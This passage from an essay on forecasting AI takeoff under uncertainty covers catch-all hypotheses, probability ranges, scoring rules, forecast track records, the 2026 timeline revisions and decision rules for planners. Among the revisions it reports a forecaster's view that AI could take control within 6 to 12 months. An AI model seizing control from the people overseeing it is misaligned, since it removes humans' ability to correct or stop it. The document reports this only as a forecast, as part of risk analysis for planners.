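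All three parts have failed in practice. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactivity also heats the Earth. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Takeoff models have been tested far less than nuclear physics, so a probability of 0.8 seems high.

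A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. One analysis put the chance that a particle collider in New York would destroy the Earth by making a strange form of matter below two in a billion per year. Its argument had around 30 steps, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about the later collider at CERN, for which a physicist mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough for a planner to adopt that number as the probability of disaster.

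Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a probability. When the model's figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt tends to raise the estimate. The reverse is true near 100%. For a figure in the middle, the correction could go either way and usually matters less.

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the problem if it can't fail for the same reasons as the first. Two independent models that each have a 20% chance of being unsound would both be unsound only 4% of the time. If both gave a probability of 1%, the total in the example would fall from 3.8% to about 1.6%. Takeoff models are rarely independent, though. Most use the same growth equation, and ten forecasts built on one equation are much weaker evidence than they seem. If half of the doubt about each of the two models is doubt about that equation, the total falls only to about 2.6%.

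### The possibility that nobody has listed

The 15% in the example is the hardest number to justify. If the model is wrong, another known model may be right, or the truth may be something that isn't on anyone's list. This last possibility is called the catch-all hypothesis.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has given a historical reason to take the catch-all seriously, which *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes as an induction from the whole history of science. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and later generations have replaced it with one the earlier scientists never considered. Today's scientists have no obvious protection against the same failure, so they too have probably overlooked serious alternatives.

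Stanford's argument is stronger for superintelligence than for physics, because forecasters have less evidence than physicists did. But it shows only that lists of possibilities tend to be incomplete, and a missing possibility may not change a particular decision. Engineers, for example, still design bridges with Newton's theory, although physicists have replaced it. Stanford also accepts that people are usually good at listing the alternatives in everyday matters. Forecasting next year's spending on chips is fairly close to an everyday matter, so the catch-all can have a small probability, but it needs a much larger one in a forecast of what a superintelligence would do with a country.

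The catch-all is hard to give a probability, and it also makes updating on new evidence difficult. A forecaster has to know how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how likely it would be under "something else". *G.A. Barnard* (2014) uses the example of the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. A chemist can use a thermometer reading to judge which melting points are more likely, provided that californium has one. But it might instead turn straight into gas, soften gradually like glass, or do something that no one has thought of, and the chemist can't say how likely the reading would be in that last case.

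Suppose that AI progress slows by half for a year. The forecaster can estimate how likely each named possibility made this slowdown, but has to guess for the catch-all:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a slowdown if true | After, if the catch-all figure is 5% | After, if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 20% | 80% | 46% | 31% |
| Slow rise | 40% | 40% | 46% | 31% |
| Fast rise | 20% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
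| Something else | 20% | Unknown | 3% | 35% |

Whatever probability we guess for the unlisted possibilities, a plateau ends up as likely as a slow rise and eight times as likely as a fast one. The guess doesn't affect comparisons between listed possibilities, and some philosophers recommend making only those comparisons. A planner can't always do that, because deciding whether to pay for protection against a plateau requires knowing the plateau's probability.

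### Updating when someone discovers a new possibility

In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules possibilities out, and the remaining ones share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. This method has no rule for adding a possibility. Columbus could have weighed the chances of drowning, turning back or reaching India, but he didn't consider finding a new continent. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes running the update backwards, so that a new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion to what they had.

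Suppose a forecaster gives a plateau 20%, a slow rise 50% and a fast rise 30%. A colleague then points out that AI could go through a growth spurt that later stalls. The forecaster decides that this deserves 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, each old figure shrinks by a fifth:

| Possibility | Before | Reverse Bayesianism | If the spurt explains the evidence for a fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 20% | 16% | 20% |
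| Slow rise | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Fast rise | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| Growth spurt | – | 20% | 20% |

A slow rise is still 2.5 times as likely as a plateau. If the forecaster later ruled out a growth spurt, ordinary updating would restore the original figures exactly. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the forecaster needs another basis for the 20%.

The right-hand column shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose the forecaster had favoured a fast rise mainly because AI research had started to accelerate. A growth spurt would begin with the same acceleration, so once the forecaster thinks of that possibility, the case for a fast rise should weaken much more than the case for a plateau. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter a friend's house, and suspects an affair. When another friend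 suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party, an affair should become less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps, first shrinking the old probabilities in proportion to make room for the new possibility, then reconsidering the evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a similar update, in which people first extend their probabilities to the new possibility and then apply the standard method. Steele and Stefánsson find the division artificial because people learn nothing new in the second step. The dispute matters little for a practical forecaster. Shrinking the old probabilities in proportion is a reasonable start, as long as the forecaster then asks whether the new possibility explains evidence that had seemed to support an old one.

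Forecasters who keep a catch-all at 20% could instead move 10 points from it to the growth spurt and leave every other figure alone. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the view that discovering a possibility always divides up something a person already believed in outline, so standard Bayesianism needs no new rule. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of "all other ways the world might be", but they accept a more modest catch-all for a rough class of things that planners suspect they have left out. This seems enough for forecasting AI, where planners often suspect something quite specific, such as an unknown bottleneck somewhere in AI research.

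### Expecting to learn of new possibilities

People can expect to think of new possibilities later without knowing what those will be. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this expectation should affect people's current probabilities, a principle they call Awareness Reflection. In their example, someone planning a day at the beach gives sunny weather 40%, cloudy weather 40% and some overlooked kind of weather, which turns out to be mist, 20%. If the planner expects that learning what the overlooked kind is would on average make them more confident in it, they should be more confident in it now. Anyone who breaks this principle could accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

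Suppose a government assigns 20% to the catch-all in its forecast of takeoff, then commissions a six-month study. It expects the study to leave the probability of what is now the catch-all at either 10% or 50%, with equal chances. The average is 30%, so the government should use 30% today. This reasoning applies only if the change comes from greater awareness, not from something that distorts judgment. A planner who expects to become more frightened after reading vivid stories about AI has no reason to adopt that fear in advance.

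The expected value of the catch-all also matters. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might judge the plan worthwhile after weighing every listed side effect, yet reject it because the unforeseen effects of large new technologies have tended to be bad. Similarly, suppose releasing a powerful AI system would bring an average benefit of 10 in the cases its developer has considered, which together have a probability of 90%. If the remaining 10% would bring an average loss of 100, the expected value is 9 − 10 = −1, and the developer shouldn't release it.

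The developer also needs to make this calculation for waiting. A delay could have unforeseen effects too, such as letting a less careful rival take the lead in a way nobody predicted. Unawareness counts against an action only if the action's overlooked consequences are likely to be worse than those of the alternative.

The loss of 100 also needs a source. Karni and Vierø (2016) include the value of undescribable consequences in a model of choice. Steele and Stefánsson interpret that value as a measure of how much a person likes surprises, and they prefer to estimate the value of such consequences from ordinary evidence, such as the record of earlier technologies. That record is a better guide than a person's liking for surprises, but it includes no technology more intelligent than its makers.

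### One number or a range

So far, every uncertain quantity has had a single value, even when that value was little more than a guess. A planner can instead represent a belief as a set of probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a committee whose members each hold a different opinion consistent with the evidence. For a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, all the members give heads a probability of about 50%. For a coin of unknown bias, their probabilities could range from 0 to 100%. Assigning 50% to both coins would hide how much less the planner knows about the second.

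Many people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. A range of probabilities for blue can explain them, because in both cases people choose the bet whose chances they know. This doesn't settle whether the preference is wise, and some economists attribute it to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

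Defenders of single probabilities reply that they can express the difference by how much a probability is likely to change when new evidence arrives, since one that rests on less evidence may change more. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, one forecaster estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecaster's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A shift of more than a year suggests that the earlier median rested on thin evidence. A reader in the first month could not have seen this from the date alone, but a range would have shown it.

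A range can also give different advice. In the takeoff example, suppose the planner thinks the chance that the model is sound lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and that the chance of a fast takeoff if it is unsound lies between 5% and 50%. The total then runs from 1.4% to 20.6%, where the single estimate was 3.8%. If an unprepared country would lose 100 from a fast takeoff, and a safeguard would prevent the whole loss, the advice depends on what the safeguard costs:

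| Cost of the safeguard | Single probability of 3.8% | Range from 1.4% to 20.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy | Buy |
| 5 | Don't buy | Undecided |
| 25 | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that probability ranges leave a planner unable to compare many options, and so unable to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that representing such cases is one of the purposes of using ranges. When the evidence doesn't show whether a safeguard costing 5 is worth buying, a method that always gives an answer hides that uncertainty. The range still settles the choice when the safeguard is cheap enough or expensive enough. For costs in between, the planner needs a further decision rule or more evidence.

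Adam Elga's objection, that using a range of probabilities can lead someone to turn down a certain gain, is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone is about to be offered two bets, one after the other, on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse, so accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. But if the person's probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100%, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, and someone who considers the bets one at a time could reasonably refuse both. Elga later acknowledged that some rules for choosing with ranges forbid this, but those rules lead to odd choices in other cases. Other philosophers think refusing both is permissible. The lesson for planners is to evaluate related measures together, because two safeguards that each look doubtful alone may protect against opposite failures.

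No amount of inconclusive evidence can narrow a probability range that runs from 0 to 100%, because such evidence never changes a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. If the range is instead 10% to 90%, evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false changes it to about 31% to 97%. A forecaster who wants to learn from evidence should therefore leave out the extremes, even though nothing seems to justify a particular cut-off.

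Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities. Suppose an AI adviser looks at the result of a fair coin toss and reports heads. The adviser either always tells the truth or always lies, and we have no idea which is more likely. Before the report, the probability of heads was exactly 50%. Afterwards it equals the probability that the adviser is honest, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The philosopher Roger White uses a puzzle like this to argue that ranges are a defective way to represent belief. Defenders of ranges answer that the report is strong evidence, but that nobody can tell whether it favors heads or tails.

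DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, accepts the charge of paralysis for people who care equally about all the consequences of their actions, however distant. The paper argues that unawareness makes the ranges so wide for them that no strategy comes out better than another. Paralysis is much less of a threat to a planner with a limited goal. A hospital that wants to keep its computers running for the next five years can ignore most of the distant future, and it has evidence about most of what could go wrong.

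### Why ignorance does not favour dramatic outcomes

A sceptic can accept all this and still object when people treat ignorance of what lies above the human level as a reason to think an explosion or a catastrophe is likely. The catch-all contains unknown obstacles and disappointments as well as disasters. Correcting for a wrong model can also lower an estimate as well as raise it. If a model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, and the other figures are the same as in the earlier example, the total falls to 75%.

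Some arguments for dramatic outcomes also rest on an unstated assumption that all the possibilities are equally likely. One is that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be bad for people, so it will probably have a bad one. Critics reply that most of the neural networks that fit their training data would fail on new data, yet trained networks usually do well on it, because training favours some networks over others. Defenders respond that someone who knew nothing about how training works should have taken such failure seriously. Both points seem right. Counting possibilities can be a reason to investigate, but forecasters should give the count less weight as they get evidence about the actual process.

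Ord and colleagues make a similar distinction when they answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two. Disaster seems just as likely if the pencil stays on the desk, so the two possibilities cancel out. A dramatic forecast about AI therefore needs a mechanism and some evidence of how strong that mechanism is.

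The sceptic's argument also undermines confident forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen, since ignorance doesn't support those either. It doesn't settle how high a probability must be to justify action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before the 1986 launch. When a choice can't wait, people have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. In the earlier example, a sceptic who puts a fast takeoff at 2% and an enthusiast who puts it at 20% should both buy the safeguard that costs 1. They would need to settle their disagreement only if the price rose to 5.

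## Checking forecasts against events and revising them

A sceptic who puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 2% and an enthusiast who puts it at 20% can't safely wait to see who is right. They can check how accurately people with similar views forecast AI developments whose outcomes are now known.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters with excellent records on short-range questions and others experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, tried to persuade one another, and revised their numbers. Prizes rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments.

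The two groups disagreed most about the distant future. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median expert's chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% and the median superforecaster's as 1%. Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened:

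| What happened by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

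The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because they all followed from the surprising speed at which language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that speed would have got all four wrong.

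### Calculating a Brier score

The Brier score measures such misses as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The Olympiad gold happened, so the superforecasters' average forecast scores (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' average forecast scores (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Both scores are terrible, but anyone who gives low probabilities will sometimes get a terrible score. Suppose there had been ten such questions with the same forecasts, and only one of the events had happened:

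- Superforecasters: (0.9545 + 9 × 0.0005) / 10 ≈ 0.096
- Experts: (0.8354 + 9 × 0.0074) / 10 ≈ 0.090

The experts' lead almost disappears. If none of the ten events had happened, the superforecasters would have won. A Brier score is therefore informative only over many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same trend.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If someone believes the chance of an event is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

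The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores almost exactly 1, although the second was far more wrong. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives them 4.6 and 13.8. It suits rare disasters better, but a forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty if the disaster happens.

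### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys cover many more AI specialists than the tournament did, though they give respondents less time and no reward for accuracy. The first large one, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about full automation of all occupations, the time given for a 50% chance was 122 years.

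The 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 as the date when they could do every occupation. An earlier survey had found a similar gap of 77 years. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the two dates should not be this far apart, and the gap makes it hard to say when researchers believe superhuman AI will arrive. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the corresponding date in the 2022 survey.

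The result of a survey forecast depends partly on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Someone who says 5% in ten years, 10% in twenty and 30% in fifty hasn't given a date for 50%, so that date depends on the curve the analysts choose.

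The researchers did better on narrower questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked milestones from the first survey, such as winning the World Series of Poker, and found that the researchers' forecasts were too early for six and too late for six, mostly by small margins, as one would expect from good median forecasts.

Forecasters did much worse on mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

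Todd found that other recent forecasts were also too slow. Most members of a forecasting panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. They had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People planning for economic disruption should therefore not assume that forecasts of it have been too slow by the same amount.

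### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential attempt to calculate when AI might become able to transform the economy was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra first estimated how much computation would be needed to train such an AI with 2020 methods. The brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and evolution may have used about 10⁴¹ to produce it. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these two anchors. The report then projected when a developer could afford the required computation, given falling chip prices, growing budgets and better algorithms.

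The median date was 2053, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043. Both now look late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the anchors, the strangest part of the method, have held up well. It finds the mistake using a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model with data from 2020 to 2025.

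The largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but efficiency roughly tripled each year. Over five years, halving the computation every two and a half years makes training 4 times as efficient, while tripling efficiency every year makes it 243 times as efficient. An error of this size could put a forecast off by decades even if its assumptions about the brain and chips were right.

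### Forecasts that proved too fast

Company leaders and some specialists have instead overestimated AI progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker by AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold came true. AI had not made radiologists obsolete by 2021, was not writing 90% of code by 2025, and was not smarter than any person by the end of that year. Agents had not joined the workforce on the promised scale. Because the tracker collects the most publicized predictions, its 20% success rate doesn't apply to forecasts in general.

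These misses also differ in size. AI was writing over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, so the prediction about code was perhaps a year or so early, at least for that company. Radiologists are still working five years after their supposed deadline. Todd suggests that what company leaders have recently promised within six months tends to happen in six to eighteen months.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving in 2027. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* points out that this was never the writers' median forecast. The scenario did contain many numbers that anyone could check, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

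The measures behind that average differed widely. The blog Second Thoughts noted that the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted at that stage, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. Revenue later overtook the scenario's forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

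### The revisions of November 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project had barely changed its forecast dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. They had become unhappy with forecasting from METR's time horizon, because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

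Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

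Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the project had graded it as far behind in February.

Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even the forecaster with the earliest dates, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November all of them thought it likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several methods pointed to similar dates for the superhuman researcher:

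| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's old model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

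This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods use figures from Anthropic or from METR's report about it. The last row has a further problem, because in August the project's most aggressive forecast gave a probability below 4% to a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the few runs that match would be right if the model were sound, but such an unlikely result is also evidence that it isn't. If a rival model had given the same result a probability of 20%, the observation would favour the rival by more than five to one. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but could not reach a firm conclusion.

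The size of the surprise also depends on METR's central figure. At 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's share of the speed-up would be about 1.2-fold, close to what the project assumed for May. Outsiders can't easily tell which end of the range is more likely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw that evidence, so its judgment deserves weight, but it was very uncertain how to interpret it.

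Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration kept compounding. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months.

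A planner should take these revisions seriously but not count each one as separate evidence. Many of the forecasters were reacting to the same report, and some had read each other's drafts. A second assessment at another company would add more evidence than ten more reactions to the first.

### Why a good record may not carry over

A forecaster with an excellent record on AI so far might still be a poor guide to what happens above the human level. Most scored questions were about whether a known trend would continue for one to three years, while questions about superintelligence concern what happens after AI has taken over the research that produced the trend. As the growth equation showed, models that fit the same early data can differ enormously in their later predictions, even though they would earn nearly the same Brier score today.

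titotal's critique of *AI 2027* gives a case of this. One of its models let each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first, however short the horizon is at the start. If the first takes four months, this curve reaches infinity after 40 months, while a steady exponential has grown about a thousandfold. During the first year the two differ by less than half a doubling, which METR's measurements could easily miss.

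A good forecasting record can also come from a fixed habit. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will beat other forecasters while progress is rapid, then confidently keep predicting it after progress levels off. Because forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together, we can't tell this habit from understanding with only a few years of results.

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so the scores don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* adds that nobody has tested superforecasters over such long periods. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. Their errors on benchmark questions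 are a reason to raise these figures, but the scores don't show by how much.

### Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating

Many people expect to become more worried about AI as it becomes more capable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that such people should already be more worried, because the probability they give a risk today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it later.

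Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance. They think there is a 60% chance that AI will be running large companies by 2030, and they would raise their estimate to 20% if that happened and lower it to 3% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 3 = 13.2%, so 5% is too low unless one of the other numbers is wrong. Perhaps raising the estimate to 20% would be an overreaction. Carlsmith thinks the more common mistake is to accept an argument in the abstract but not believe it until the danger is visible, even when fully expecting to see it.

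As in the catch-all example, the argument doesn't cover changes that come from fear or fashion. It also concerns the average change, not the most likely one. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could consistently expect a 90% chance of raising that estimate to 11% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 1%, since the average is still 10%. This person will probably be slightly more worried next year but has no reason to be more worried now.

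The rule also doesn't apply directly to median dates. If the chance of superhuman AI is about 7% every year, the median is about ten years away. After a year in which nothing happens, it is still about ten years away, so the median date has moved a year later. That shift was predictable and doesn't imply a mistake. A series of revisions towards earlier dates is therefore a reason to look for bias, but doesn't prove it.

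### A routine for revision

Suppose a research ministry wants to know whether the acceleration at Anthropic will compound or soon stall. It could keep its forecast up to date in four steps.

1. **Write down the model and what it implies within a year.** Early in 2025 there were good arguments that progress would become very fast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described what that might have looked like: a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 managed a little over two. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days to 135, so progress was somewhat faster than before, but the fastest scenario had failed.

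2. **Choose observations that the rival models predict differently.** Higher benchmark scores next spring would fit both of the ministry's models. A better test is the pace of progress in a repeat of METR's assessment in May 2027. Suppose the ministry starts at 50% for each model, and expects a pace of at least three times the old one with 60% probability if the acceleration compounds and 10% if it is a spurt. A result of 3.5 would then raise compounding to 86%, and a result of 2.2 would lower it to 31%.

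3. **Set review dates in advance.** The AI Futures Project tries to revise its forecasts every quarter. Fixed dates make it harder to revise only after dramatic news and overlook months in which little happened. A yearly review would be too slow at present. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, the forecast already seemed much too conservative.

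4. **Record which assumption failed, and change that one.** Todd traced several misses to two errors. One was to split the difference between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The other was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd's forecasts improved after correcting both. If the ministry had simply moved every date two years earlier, it would also have moved its forecasts for employment, which had been about right.

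## Choosing a plan that does not depend on one forecast

A ministry has to choose a plan before it knows whether AI capabilities will plateau, rise slowly or rise fast, however often it revises its forecast. Suppose it has three options. Under "assume slow", it relies on existing regulators and spends nothing extra. Under "prepare for fast", it immediately pays for emergency teams, secure data centres and backups for essential services. Under "proceed in stages", it builds a small part of those protections now and adds the rest if AI progress speeds up. The illustrative losses below are in billions of dollars and include the cost of the plan and the damage it fails to prevent.

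| Plan | Plateau | Slow rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume slow | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Prepare for fast | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proceed in stages | 1 | 2 | 6 |

### Three decision rules, three answers

A cautious ministry might choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case loss is 10 for "assume slow", 6 for "proceed in stages" and 4 for "prepare for fast", so the ministry would prepare for a fast rise.

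It could instead use minimax regret. The regret of a plan is how much more it loses than the best plan for the future that actually occurs. In a fast rise the best plan loses 4, so "assume slow", which loses 10, has a regret of 6. The ministry finds the largest regret for each plan and picks the plan where this is smallest, which is "proceed in stages":

| Plan | Plateau | Slow rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
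|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume slow | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Prepare for fast | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Proceed in stages | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the ministry is willing to put probabilities on the three futures, it can choose the plan with the lowest expected loss. Any of the three plans can then come out best:

| Plateau / slow / fast | Assume slow | Prepare for fast | Proceed in stages | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
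| 60% / 35% / 5% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | Assume slow |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 | Proceed in stages |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 6.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | Prepare for fast |

Each rule has a weakness. Someone who minimises the worst loss ignores how likely it is, and would prepare for a fast rise even if its chance were one in a million. Under minimax regret, adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which of the other plans ranks first. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme that loses 9 in a plateau, 9 in a slow rise and nothing in a fast one. The smallest possible loss in a fast rise falls from 4 to 0, so the largest regret of "proceed in stages" increases to 6, while that of "prepare for fast" stays at 4. Adding the crash programme would therefore make the ministry switch to "prepare for fast", even though it has rejected the programme itself.

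Choosing by expected loss avoids both problems but requires probabilities, which may be little more than guesses. Rough probabilities are often enough. If a plateau and a slow rise are equally likely, "proceed in stages" has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a fast rise is between about 11% and 56%. Two officials who put that chance at 15% and 50% can therefore agree on the plan, and an official whose estimate is a range within those limits can also choose it.

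### Robust decision making

A robust plan works acceptably well in many plausible futures, though it may not be the best plan for any of them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method for finding robust plans, partly in response to a dispute over combat simulations. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics asked what use that insight was.

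Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave one answer in 2003. They argued that planners should stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests. Analysts usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan. In robust decision making they start from a plan and look for the futures in which it fails:

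1. The people affected by the decision agree on their goals, the options, the main uncertainties and a computer model that connects them.
2. Analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how a proposed plan performs.
3. They search the results for the combination of conditions that best separates the failures from the successes.
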